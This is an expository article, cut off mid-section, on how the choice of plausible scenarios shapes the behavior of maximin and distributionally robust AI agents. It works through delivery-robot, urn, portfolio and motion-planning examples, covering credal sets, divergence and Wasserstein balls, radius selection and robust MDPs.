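# How the choice of plausible scenarios shapes the behavior of worst-case-reasoning AI agents

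## Deciding by the worst plausible case

Worst-case reasoning is a way of choosing under uncertainty in which an agent works out how badly each available action could turn out and takes the one whose worst outcome is least bad. Statisticians, economists, operations researchers and AI safety researchers have all developed versions of the idea. In artificial intelligence, the agent is a program that picks actions, such as a robot's controller or a language model with access to tools. Few designers want such a program to guard against everything imaginable, so they supply a limited set of scenarios that count as plausible, and the program considers the worst case only within that set. Two agents facing the same decision with the same payoffs can therefore act differently because their sets of scenarios differ.

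The more usual rule is to maximize expected value. The agent holds one probability distribution $P$ over the possible states of the world $s$, and scores an action $a$ by its average payoff $u(a,s)$:

$$V_P(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s).$$

It then takes the action with the highest score. A worst-case agent instead holds a set $\mathcal{C}$ of distributions, its *plausible set*, and chooses by

$$\max_a\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}} V_P(a).$$

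This rule is called *maximin*, or minimax by writers who count losses rather than payoffs. If $\mathcal{C}$ has only one member, maximin gives the same choices as maximizing expected value.

A maximin agent judges an action by its lowest expected value across the plausible scenarios, each of which is a probability distribution over outcomes. Because the agent averages over outcomes within each scenario, it will accept a small chance of disaster if the average is high enough. Protecting against bad luck under a known distribution requires a different criterion, such as conditional value-at-risk, which is the mean loss over the worst fraction of outcomes. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) combines this criterion with a set of plausible distributions.

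### A delivery robot

Suppose a delivery robot has one parcel and three options. A bold route across a main road scores 10 if the robot succeeds and −100 if it fails. A cautious route along footpaths scores 4 if it succeeds and −10 if it fails. Staying at the depot scores 0. The robot fails with the same probability $p$ on either route, and its designer knows only that $p$ is between 0 and $r$.

The expected value of the bold route is $10(1-p)-100p = 10-110p$, and that of the cautious route is $4(1-p)-10p = 4-14p$. Both fall as $p$ rises, so the worst plausible case is always $p=r$, and the agent compares $10-110r$, $4-14r$ and 0. The bold route is best when $10-110r$ exceeds $4-14r$, which means $r$ is below $6/96 = 0.0625$. The cautious route is best from there until $4-14r$ reaches zero, at $r = 4/14$ or about 0.286. For larger $r$, the robot stays at the depot.

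Now let the true failure probability be 0.15. The three options are then really worth −6.5, 1.9 and 0.

| $r$ | Worst case, bold | Worst case, cautious | Worst case, staying | Choice | True value of the choice if $p=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 0 | bold | −6.5 |
| 0.15 | −6.5 | 1.9 | 0 | cautious | 1.9 |
| 0.20 | −12 | 1.2 | 0 | cautious | 1.9 |
| 0.40 | −34 | −1.6 | 0 | staying | 0 |

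An expected-value agent with the same information would need a prior (a probability distribution over the possible values of $p$) on the interval. If that prior is uniform, the agent acts as though $p$ were $r/2$, because the payoffs are linear in $p$. With $r = 0.12$, it scores the bold route at 3.4 and the cautious one at 3.16, so it crosses the road. The maximin agent scores them at −3.2 and 2.32, so it takes the footpath.

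### The floor

An action's worst-case value is its smallest expected value over the plausible set. Two facts explain both the appeal of maximin and most of its problems.

If the true distribution belongs to the plausible set, the worst-case value of an action is never higher than its true expected value. This is because the worst-case value is the minimum of the action's expected values over all distributions in the set, including the true one.

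Enlarging the plausible set can lower the worst-case value but never raise it, because the new minimum is taken over all the old distributions as well as the added ones.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that maximin is relevant to safety because it gives the agent "a lower-bound guarantee, rather than an average-case prediction". That guarantee depends on the agent's set including the true scenario. With $r=0.05$, the robot sets out with a guarantee of at least 4.5, but the actual value is −6.5 because 0.15 was not in its set. With $r=0.40$, the guarantee holds, but the guaranteed value is zero.

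The floor also does not track actual performance. Widening the robot's interval from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the floor of its chosen action from 4.5 to 1.2 but raises the action's true value from −6.5 to 1.9. Widening it to 0.40 lowers the true value to 0. As the interval widens, the floor never rises, while the true value of the choice can rise and then fall, and the calculation does not show where it turns.

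### Where the rule comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald outlined the theory in 1939 and presented it in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The book starts from an experimenter who knows only that the true distribution belongs to some class $\Omega$, which is the plausible set. Wald thought minimax a reasonable solution when a prior over the class "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". He treats the class as given, calling it "a datum of the decision problem", and his theory includes no method for choosing it.

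Wald also described the decision as a two-player game in which the experimenter picks a procedure and an adversary, Nature, picks the true distribution. He conceded that Nature can hardly want to do harm, and suggested only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. The adversary in this literature is nearly always just a way of describing the minimum. In this game, under weak conditions, a minimax choice is also the best choice for an expected-value agent who holds the least favorable prior, the one that makes the best achievable result as poor as possible. For the robot, that prior puts all its weight on $p=r$.

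Economists derived the rule from preferences. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, begin with Daniel Ellsberg's experiment. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, black or red, in an unknown proportion. A correct bet on the color of a ball drawn from either urn pays $100. Many people are indifferent between black and red within each urn but prefer to bet on urn A whichever color wins. No single prior fits this pattern, because it would have to give both black and red from urn B a probability below one half.

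A set of priors fits it easily. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, lets the chance of drawing black from urn B, the unknown urn, range from 0.3 to 0.7. If a win is worth 1, a bet on black from B has a worst-case value of 0.3. A bet on red from B has the same worst-case value, because the chance of red is 0.3 when the chance of black is 0.7. Either bet on A is worth 0.5.

The standard justification for the rule is still a 1989 journal article by Gilboa and Schmeidler. They list conditions on an agent's preferences and prove that the agent meets them exactly when it ranks actions by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors. Most of the conditions are routine: a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and a preference for actions that do at least as well in every state. The theory differs from ordinary expected utility in how it treats mixtures.

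Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two bets on urn B to hold, each with a worst-case value of 0.3. The combined bet wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so its worst-case value is 0.5. The usual independence axiom rules out preferring this mixture to both bets when the agent is indifferent between them, because the agent must stay indifferent after mixing each of them with any third bet, including one of the original pair. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures with a prize that is the same in every state, a condition they call certainty-independence. They add uncertainty aversion, the condition that a mixture of two equally good actions is never worse than either.

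By the theorem, an agent's preferences also determine its set of priors uniquely, unless the agent is indifferent among everything. This doesn't help an engineer who has to specify the set before there are any preferences to derive it from, because every non-empty closed convex set, however foolish, produces preferences that satisfy the theorem's conditions.

### Why give up a single prior

One reason to decide by the worst plausible case is that the evidence may not support a single probability. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for cases where calculation or past statistics give the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases too unusual to group with others. *Knightian uncertainty* now means uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*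 (2014) gives the example of someone who puts the chance of a temperature rise of more than four degrees by 2080 at 0.75. That person would struggle to defend 0.75 against 0.7497.

For a single decision, Knight saw "no difference for conduct" between the two kinds of uncertainty, because a person forms some estimate and then treats it like any other probability. He did not conclude that people should plan for the worst. Bayesians, who represent belief by one probability distribution and update it on evidence, still argue much the same way. They say the agent has to act, so it may as well use its best estimate, adjusted for whatever it suspects it has overlooked.

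Ellsberg's urns do not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments find avoidance of the unknown urn to be rarer than commonly supposed, and that people may avoid it because they suspect the person offering the bet has rigged it. Hill adds that with ten colors instead of two, people tend to favor the unknown urn. In any case, how people bet is weak evidence about how to build an AI agent.

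For AI agents, the stronger argument for maximin is that the agent's hypotheses may leave out the true environment. A learning problem is *realizable* if they include it, and the best guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that they do. Aryal and colleagues consider this implausible in open-ended use. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no hypothesis class that a computer can handle will include a complete description of it. A Bayesian agent in that position can become confidently wrong. Maximin's guaranteed minimum also depends on the true environment lying inside a set, but this condition is easier to meet because a set can include a range of environments without listing or weighting them. Maximin makes an agent cautious, and critics say that taking this caution to the limit would rule out ordinary life. A rival rule from Leonard Savage minimizes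 the greatest regret, where regret is how far an action falls short of the best action for a given scenario.

### What may vary, where the set sits, how large it is

One of the most common kinds of plausible set is the *credal set*. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is a closed, convex set of probability measures. Each measure assigns precise probabilities, and the set as a whole represents one state of belief. Closedness means that the set includes its boundary, so a worst member exists in ordinary finite problems. Convexity means that the set includes every mixture of its members. Adding these mixtures cannot lower the minimum expected value, because the expected value under a mixture of two distributions lies between their separate expected values.

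A designer has to decide what may vary. For agents that act in steps, the usual framework is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards and a *transition kernel*, a table of the probabilities of each next state, which depend only on the present state and action. In the robot's case, $p$ is an entry in the transition kernel and the payoffs are rewards. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) separately covers uncertain rewards, jointly uncertain rewards and transitions, and transition probabilities that change over time.

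The choice of plausible scenarios matters even in the small example. The robot treats staying at the depot as safe only because its designer fixed that payoff at 0. Suppose the parcel might be medicine, and failing to deliver it could reduce the payoff by up to 5. The worst case for staying is then −5, so the robot prefers the cautious route until $4-14r$ falls to −5, at an $r$ of about 0.643 instead of 0.286. A robot that stays home on an icy day may do so because of the ice, or because nobody thought to make a column of the payoff table uncertain.

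Plausible sets usually also have a center, the *nominal model*, which is the designer's best single estimate of the world. Moving the midpoint of the robot's interval changes its behavior even if the interval stays 0.05 wide. With a midpoint of 0.025, the upper end is 0.05 and the robot is bold. With a midpoint of 0.125, the upper end is 0.15 and the robot is cautious. With a midpoint of 0.3, the robot stays where it is. An agent with a large plausible set around a badly wrong nominal model can do worse than one that uses only a good nominal model.

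The *radius* is how far a scenario may lie from the nominal model and still count as plausible. Löhr and colleagues use evidence to set it, centering the set of plausible models on the one that best fits the data and keeping every model whose likelihood is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best one's. At $\alpha=1$ the set contains only the best-fitting model, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it grows to include every distribution. For a fixed $\alpha$, the set shrinks with more data.

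Applied to the robot, the recipe gives a formula for $r$. Suppose the robot has made $n$ trips without a failure. The likelihood of that record is $(1-p)^n$, which is greatest at $p=0$, where it equals 1. The plausible values are those with $(1-p)^n \ge \alpha$, so

$$r = 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the robot stays at the depot until it has a record of 7 clean trips, takes the footpath when it has 7 to 35, and crosses the road from 36 on. With $\alpha = 0.01$, it switches to the footpath at 14 and to the road at 72. After the same 40 clean trips, the first robot therefore crosses the road while the second takes the footpath.

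The driving record doesn't determine the right $\alpha$, and the robot's behavior doesn't show why a designer chose a particular value. Hill reports a theorem that, of two maximin agents with the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when its set of priors contains the other's. So a wide set may mean that little evidence was available, or that somebody wanted a careful machine.

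## Distributions close to the data: distributionally robust optimization

A designer often has some data about the world and some reason to distrust it. *Distributionally robust optimization*, or DRO, deals with this by building the plausible set out of probability distributions that lie close to the data. People in this field usually count costs instead of payoffs, so they write the maximin rule the other way up:

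$$\min_{x}\;\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

Here $x$ is the decision, $\xi$ is the uncertain quantity, $\ell$ is the loss and $\mathcal{C}$ is the plausible set. The symbol sup means the maximum, or the smallest upper bound if there is no maximum.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2019) traces the approach to the operations researcher Herbert Scarf, who worked out how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. It places DRO between ordinary stochastic optimization, where the set of plausible distributions contains only one, and classical robust optimization, where the set contains every distribution over the possible outcomes and only the worst outcome counts. An agent's position between the two depends on how its designer defines "close" to the data.

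### What each kind of set contains

Suppose the delivery robot has made ten trips. Eight were on time, one was 10 minutes late and one was 20 minutes late. The *empirical distribution* $\hat P$ gives each recorded trip a probability of one tenth, so the mean delay is 3 minutes and the variance is 41. A customer refuses any parcel that is at least 30 minutes late, and delays never exceed an hour. The designer wants to know how likely a refusal could be.

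A *moment set* contains every distribution with given summary statistics. With the mean fixed at 3 and the variance at 41, a standard inequality caps the chance of a refusal at $41/(41+27^2)$, or about 5.3 percent. The distribution that reaches this cap has only two possible delays, 30 minutes and about 1.5 minutes, which is unlike anything in the robot's record. The set also excludes ordinary distributions whose mean isn't exactly 3, so it would miss the true distribution if the true mean delay were 4 minutes. A designer can fix this by giving the mean a range.

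A *divergence ball* compares probabilities outcome by outcome. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the general form, which for a finite list of outcomes is

$$\sum_i \hat p_i\,\phi\!\left(\frac{q_i}{\hat p_i}\right)\le\rho,$$

where $\phi$ is a convex function with $\phi(1)=0$ and $\rho$ is the radius. Choosing $\phi(t)=t\ln t-t+1$ gives the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)=\sum_i q_i\ln(q_i/\hat p_i)$. Choosing $\phi(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence.

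Neither ball contains a distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome missing from the data. If $Q$ gives probability $q>0$ to an outcome with $\hat p=0$, the KL sum includes $q\ln(q/0)$ and the chi-squared sum includes $q^2/0$. Both terms are infinite, so $Q$ lies outside both balls at every finite radius. The adversary can make the two late trips more likely but cannot add a later one, and the chance of a refusal is zero throughout both balls. In this example, raising the KL radius above $\ln 10$, about 2.3, has no effect, because the ball already contains every distribution over the recorded delays.

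*Total variation* distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other. It stays finite when probability moves to outcomes that don't appear in the data, so the adversary can use those outcomes if the designer has included them in the list of possible outcomes. With a radius of 0.1 and delays of up to 60 minutes on the list, the adversary can move a tenth of the total probability from "on time" to "an hour late".

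The *Wasserstein distance* also counts how far the probability moves. It is the smallest possible sum of probability moved times distance moved when turning one distribution into the other. With a radius of 1 minute, the adversary can shift the 20-minute trip, which has probability 0.1, to 30 minutes, since $0.1\times 10=1$. The chance of a refusal then becomes 10 percent.

| Set around the ten trips | Largest mean delay (minutes) | Largest chance of a refusal |
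|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, variance 41 | 3 | 5.3% |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 6.2 | 0 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 9 | 10% |
| Wasserstein, radius 1 minute | 4 | 10% |

The worst-case mean delay is longer in the KL ball than in the Wasserstein ball, but the KL ball contains no distributions in which refusals occur. A robot using the KL ball instead of the Wasserstein ball would therefore be more careful if it minimizes mean delay, but would take no precautions if it minimizes refusals.

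In a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, outcomes at least a distance $d$ from everything in the data can have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon/d$. A distant disaster therefore gets little weight, and the designer's choice of distance measure determines which disasters count as distant. *DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026), which plans paths for robots around moving obstacles, measures the distance between two obstacle poses as the change in position plus the obstacle's size times its change in orientation, so that rotation also counts in units of length. This measure is sensible for obstacles, but there is no equally natural distance between a late parcel and a parcel in the river.

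The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also determines whether the robot allows for any chance of failure when the data contain none. After 40 trips without a failure, the empirical probability of failure is zero. The ball $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)\le\rho$ then contains only $p=0$, so the robot crosses the main road however large $\rho$ is. In the reverse order, $\mathrm{KL}(\hat P\|Q)$ equals $-\ln(1-p)$, which is finite for every $p<1$, so the ball includes positive failure probabilities. A radius of $\ln(1/\alpha)/n$ in that order gives exactly the likelihood rule of Löhr and colleagues, with its upper limit of $1-\alpha^{1/n}$, or about 0.056 at $\alpha=0.1$ and $n=40$.

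### How the worst case becomes a penalty

DRO is practical even when the set of distributions is infinite, because the inner maximum often reduces to a simple formula. The formula also shows what sort of caution a set produces.

Take a KL ball of radius $\rho$ and a cost $Z$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the nominal model. A duality argument, which Shapiro and colleagues use, turns the search over distributions into a search over one positive number $\lambda$:

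$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|\hat P)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[Z]=\inf_{\lambda>0}\left\{\lambda\rho+\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\!\left[e^{Z/\lambda}\right]\right\}.$$

For a small radius the best $\lambda$ is large, and the second term is then close to $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$. That leaves $\lambda\rho+\mu+\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$ to minimize. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2\rho}$, and substituting this back gives

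$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}.$$

So an agent with a small KL ball behaves like one that adds a multiple of the spread to the average loss. For the ten trips, at a radius of 0.01, this formula gives 3.91 minutes and the exact worst case is 3.94. At a radius of 0.1, the formula gives 5.86 minutes and the exact worst case is 6.21, so the approximation is already noticeably less accurate.

Because the penalty grows with the spread of an action's costs, it also penalizes good surprises. An action whose cost is occasionally much lower than expected has a large spread, so it scores worse, since the adversary can make those good outcomes rarer. An action with the same cost on every recorded trip, as in the example of the 40 clean trips, has no spread and so gets no penalty at any radius.

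A total variation ball gives a tail average. With radius $\theta$, the adversary removes a share $\theta$ of the probability from the cheapest outcomes and puts it on the most expensive outcome available. The remaining share $1-\theta$ keeps its place, so the worst-case mean is

$$\theta\,\ell_{\max}+(1-\theta)\times(\text{mean cost over the worst } 1-\theta \text{ of outcomes}).$$

For the ten trips at $\theta=0.1$, this is $0.1\times 60+0.9\times 3.33$, or 9 minutes. The second term is a conditional value-at-risk, the tail mean that the previous section distinguished from maximin. *Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control With Total Variation Distance* (Dixit, Ahmadi and Burdick, 2022) uses a reformulation of this kind to make robust control problems solvable. Averaging over the bad tail of one distribution is the same as taking a worst case over a set of distributions that caps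 how far the adversary may multiply any probability. Quantilizers apply a similar cap to actions.

For a Wasserstein ball the penalty depends on how steeply the cost changes. If moving the outcome by one unit of distance changes the cost by at most $L$, then rearranging probability at a total expense of $\varepsilon$ can raise the mean cost by at most $L\varepsilon$. Beklaryan and colleagues prove a version for the mean over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes. Their cost is lost clearance, for which $L=1$, and they show that

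$$\text{worst-case tail mean}\;\le\;\text{tail mean in the data}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\beta^{1/k}}.$$

The exponent $k$ is the order of the Wasserstein distance, which is 1 in the definition above. Higher orders penalize moving probability over long distances more heavily. Because of the division by $\beta$, even a modest radius can add a lot of clearance. If the robot guards against the worst 5 percent of outcomes, each centimeter of radius adds 20 centimeters of clearance at order 1 and about 4.5 centimeters at order 2.

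An example in *Distributionally Robust CVaR-Based Safety Filtering for Motion Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2023) shows how suddenly a larger Wasserstein radius can make a position count as unsafe. A robot and an obstacle, each with a radius of 0.3, have a gap of about 1.01 between them. The robot's position counts as safe at Wasserstein radii of 0.05 and 0.1 but unsafe at 0.2. The example averages over the worst fifth of outcomes, so by the formula a Wasserstein radius of 0.2 adds $0.2/0.2=1.0$ to the clearance the robot needs. That is nearly the whole gap, and the scatter in the obstacle's position takes up the rest.

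### Experiments with the radius

Zolanvari and Cherukuri (2021), in *Data-driven distributionally robust iterative risk-constrained model predictive control*, tested several radii on a simulated robot that makes the same journey 20 times, from (0, 0) to (5, 3). A square obstacle with sides of 0.4 jumps at random among fifteen positions on a diagonal line through (2, 2). The robot begins with five observations of the obstacle and adds one at every time step. It also replans at every step, looking five steps ahead.

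The plausible set is a total variation ball around the observed frequencies of the fifteen positions. The planner measures how deep inside the obstacle the robot would be, averages this over the worst 5 percent of cases, and requires that average to be at most 0.02 for every distribution in the ball. Before its first journey, the robot also receives one path that is safe wherever the obstacle goes, and each plan must end at a point on a path that currently passes the safety check.

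Zolanvari and Cherukuri tried radii of 0.000005, 0.0005, 0.05 and 0.5. The first journey was much the same at every radius because all four robots relied on the same initial safe path, but the differences then grew. At small radii the robot passed close to the obstacle, which reduced the sum of its distance from the target and its control effort, but it collided on more journeys. At 0.5 it stopped exploring and stayed safe. At 0.0005 it moved closer during the first few journeys and then backed away as data accumulated, because the planner rechecks old paths against the new data and drops those that fail.

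In theory, the safety constraint in this experiment was the same at a total variation radius of 0.05 as at 0.5. Once the radius reaches the tail fraction, which is 0.05 here, the adversary can fill the entire tail with the worst position, and the observed frequencies no longer affect the constraint. Any difference between those two runs would therefore have to come from the numerical solver, which faces a non-convex problem.

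A follow-up paper, *Iterative risk-constrained model predictive control* (2023), supports this. In its experiment, which uses two robots, a larger obstacle and a tail fraction of 0.2, exploration stops at a radius of 0.2. A designer who took 0.5 from the earlier experiment as the danger level would have been wrong by a factor of more than two. The radius can only be interpreted together with the risk measure it is used with.

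In *Distributionally robust risk map for learning-based motion planning and control*, Hakobyan and Yang (2021) measure the trade-off in a different test. A simulated car drives on a highway with two other vehicles. It learns to predict their movements and puts a Wasserstein ball around each prediction. The collision figures come from 1,000 runs for each ball radius, with random noise in the predictions.

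| Radius | Total cost of the journey | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3222.64 | 0.052 |
| 0.01 | 3224.32 | 0.034 |
| 0.05 | 3302.63 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 3796.14 | 0.024 |

Increasing the radius from its smallest value to 0.05 nearly halves the collision rate and raises the cost by 2.5 percent. Increasing it further to 0.1 raises the cost by another 15 percent and results in four fewer collisions in a thousand runs, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the safety gain therefore came from the first increase, and the second wasn't worth the added cost. The noise was small, though, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 on a map where the car has a radius of 1. Larger prediction errors might have justified the widest ball.

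Hakobyan and Yang also tested a junction where another vehicle seems about to turn right and then swings left. A planner that treated the predicted path as correct and one that limited the probability of collision both failed to find a way through. The robust planner succeeded at every radius tested. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ball, because the robust planner also used a tail average, which is stricter than a limit on probability.

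Portfolios show the effect of a very large radius more cleanly. Let an investor split money between two funds with estimated returns of 8 and 5 percent, and put a Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the estimates, measuring the distance between two pairs of returns by adding up the differences. The portfolio's return then changes by at most the largest share per unit of distance. If the first fund gets a share $x$ of at least one half, the worst-case return is

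$$5+3x-\varepsilon x.$$

The investor puts everything into the first fund when $\varepsilon$ is below 3 and splits the money evenly when it is above 3. At $\varepsilon=10$ the investor would still split it evenly if the estimates were 14 and 5, so the data no longer influence the decision.

In 2018, Peyman Mohajerin Esfahani and Daniel Kuhn published a ten-asset portfolio simulation that follows this pattern. As they increased the radius, the portfolios moved toward equal shares of each asset. Performance on new data improved up to a critical radius and then got worse. Portfolios built with a very small radius were fitted to noise in the estimates, while those built with a very large radius didn't reflect real differences between the assets.

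### Choosing the radius from data

One way to choose the radius is to make the ball a confidence region, large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95 percent probability. *Sensor-Based Distributionally Robust Control for Safe Robot Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2024) does this for Wasserstein balls, with a radius that depends on the number of samples and the confidence level. If the samples are independent and the world does not change, the floor from the previous section holds with the chosen probability.

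General guarantees for Wasserstein balls can require a lot of data, because the radius shrinks slowly when outcomes have many dimensions, roughly as $N^{-1/d}$ for $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions when $d$ is above 2. The pose of an object in space has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation, so halving the radius takes about 64 times as much data. Zolanvari and Cherukuri note that a confidence level close to 1 requires a large set, which makes the robot conservative. They also prove that, under a continuity condition, the cost of the journey never rises from one attempt to the next if each new set lies inside the old one. They concede that this nesting is hard to guarantee, since new observations move the ball's center as well as change its size.

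A more practical method is to choose the radius using held-out data. The designer builds balls of several radii from part of the data, lets the agent choose an action with each, and keeps the radius whose action does best on the rest. This measures performance directly and usually gives a smaller ball. But the held-out data come from the same source as the rest, so the method corrects for a small sample but not for a change in the world. It also handles rare disasters poorly. If one trip in a thousand ends in a serious accident, 200 held-out trips will include no accident 82 percent of the time, and the test will then favor the radius that makes the agent less cautious.

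A designer can also size the ball for the decision at hand. This ball can be much smaller than a confidence region, which has to get every probability roughly right at once, because the agent only needs its worst-case estimate to be at least as high as the true expected loss of the action it takes.

Suppose there are 15 possible outcomes, as with the obstacle's positions, and 100 observations that include all of them. By standard large-sample theory, a KL ball contains the truth with 95 percent probability at a radius of about $23.7/200=0.118$, where 23.7 comes from the chi-squared distribution with 14 degrees of freedom. Now compare what a single action needs. The usual one-sided 95 percent bound on a mean cost is $\mu+1.645\,\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, and the small-ball formula gives $\mu+\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. Setting them equal gives

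$$\rho=\frac{1.645^2}{2N}\approx 0.0135.$$

The confidence region is almost nine times as large, and its penalty on the spread is about three times as large. The guarantee can therefore hold with a much smaller ball, even though that ball will often exclude the true distribution. But this calculation covers only one action fixed in advance. An agent that searches through thousands of actions tends to find the one whose value the data overstate most, and the bound for that action can fail more than 5 percent of the time.

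*Addressing Behavior Model Inaccuracies for Safe Motion Control in Uncertain Dynamic Environments* (2024) describes a common practice that is cruder than any of these methods, which is to set the radius large enough to cover the largest plausible shift. It proposes instead to vary the radius with the accuracy of the model that predicts how others will move, up to a maximum. The designer still chooses that maximum and a number that determines how sharply the radius responds to accuracy.

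Beklaryan and colleagues, writing in late 2026, divide the radius into a part for sampling error, which comes from the confidence bounds, and a part for bias in the prediction model, which comes from held-out prediction errors. This is an improvement in principle, because more samples from a biased predictor shrink only the part for sampling error. A planner that looks several steps ahead can also use a different radius for each obstacle and each step, to allow for predictions that get worse with time.

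In their own experiments, they did neither calculation. They chose fixed radii by trial and claimed no statistical coverage for them. Their planner still performed well. Over 100 simulated runs in each scenario, it had no collisions when controlling a ground vehicle and one when controlling a Crazyflie, a small quadrotor. In five runs with a real Crazyflie, it was the only planner tested that avoided collisions and had a positive average minimum clearance. These runs support the choice of radius for those robots and obstacles, but nobody checked that the true distribution lay in the ball, as the theoretical guarantee requires.

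### Changing the shape of the set

A single radius controls caution in every direction, and this can fail completely. In 2018, Weihua Hu and colleagues proved that robust training over divergence balls can produce the same classifier as ordinary training.

The reason is easy to see if the cost is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Let a classifier have an error rate $e$ on the data. To do the most harm, the adversary scales up all the wrong answers by the same factor and scales down all the right ones. For a chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case error rate is

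$$e+\sqrt{\rho\,e(1-e)},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. This depends on nothing but $e$, and it rises with $e$ until it reaches 1. A classifier with 5 percent errors has a worst case of 11.9 percent at $\rho=0.1$, and one with 10 percent errors has a worst case of 19.5 percent. The lower error rate wins at every radius until the worst cases reach 1 and tie. So the designer goes to the trouble of robust training and gets back the classifier that fits the data best.

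Hu and colleagues attributed the problem partly to the width of the set, which lets the adversary reweight individual examples freely. Their remedy was a *structured set*, in which only the proportions of certain groups can change. Suppose 90 percent of the data come from a majority group. Classifier A is wrong on 1 percent of the majority and 41 percent of the minority, or 5 percent overall. Classifier B is wrong on 6 percent of each. A divergence ball favors A. If only the minority's share can change, and it can rise to 30 percent, A's worst-case error is 13 percent while B's stays at 6. B has the lower worst-case error whenever the minority's share can exceed 12.5 percent. The structured set excludes most of the distributions in the ball, yet it makes the agent more careful about the people it was failing. The method depends on somebody having identified the right groups.

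In 2023, Mathijs Schuurmans and Panagiotis Patrinos proposed *cost-aware sets*, whose shape depends on the decision being made. In the basic construction, the designer uses part of the data to find a provisional action and the rest to calculate an upper bound $b$ on that action's expected cost, with 95 percent confidence. The plausible set then contains every distribution under which the provisional action's expected cost is at most $b$. This set has a 95 percent probability of containing the true distribution, and the worst-case expected cost of the agent's chosen action never exceeds $b$. Some distributions in the set lie very far from the data. They can't push the provisional action's expected cost above $b$, but they can make other actions look terrible, so the agent will switch only to an action that performs well under nearly every distribution.

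Shapiro and colleagues keep a ball but stop treating everything inside one big set alike. Their *Bayesian DRO* starts from a family of distributions with an unknown parameter $\theta$. Bayes' rule gives a *posterior*, the probability of each $\theta$ after seeing the data. The method puts a small ball $\mathcal{C}_\theta$ around the distribution for each $\theta$, finds the worst case in each ball, and averages these worst cases by the posterior:

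$$\min_x\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\text{posterior}}\left[\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{C}_\theta}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(x,\xi)]\right].$$

They contrast this with using what they call a "blanket" set, which covers every value of the parameter, and judging each action by the worst value in the set. Suppose the delivery robot's posterior gives a 99 percent chance to a failure probability of 0.05 and a 1 percent chance to 0.40. With a blanket set that includes both values, the footpath is worth −1.6, so the robot stays at the depot. Now suppose the robot uses Bayesian DRO, and each small ball allows the failure probability to rise by up to 0.02. The weighted average of the two worst cases corresponds to a failure probability of 0.0735. The footpath is then worth 2.97 and the road 1.92, so the robot takes the footpath. Without the balls, it would cross the road.

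In exchange, the robot loses its guaranteed minimum. If the failure probability really is 0.40, the trip along the footpath is worth −1.6. The method also needs a prior over the parameter, and the lack of a defensible prior was a main reason for using maximin. Defenders can answer that the evidence often makes some scenarios very unlikely, and that an agent ignores this evidence if it lets a scenario with a 1 percent probability fully determine its behavior.

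The small balls serve a separate purpose, which is to cover errors in the family itself. Shapiro and colleagues prove that if the family leaves out the true distribution, the posterior still converges as data accumulate, to the member of the family closest to the truth in KL divergence. More data doesn't shrink the remaining gap, so if a designer lets the radius fall to zero as the record grows, the agent will end up confident in the wrong distribution. The designer must again use judgment to decide how large to keep the balls. Shapiro and colleagues compare their method in simulations with KL and Wasserstein balls around the raw data, and conclude that the choice among the three for problems in general is still open.

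## Uncertain dynamics: robust Markov decision processes

An agent that acts in steps needs a distribution over next states for every state and action, and its designer may be unsure of all of them. The plausible set then has to settle a question that doesn't arise for a single distribution, which is whether errors in different parts of the transition kernel can occur together. A *robust Markov decision process* is an MDP whose plausible set $\mathcal{C}$ contains whole kernels $P$. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions, that solves

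$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{C}}\;R(\pi,P),\qquad R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\bigr].$$

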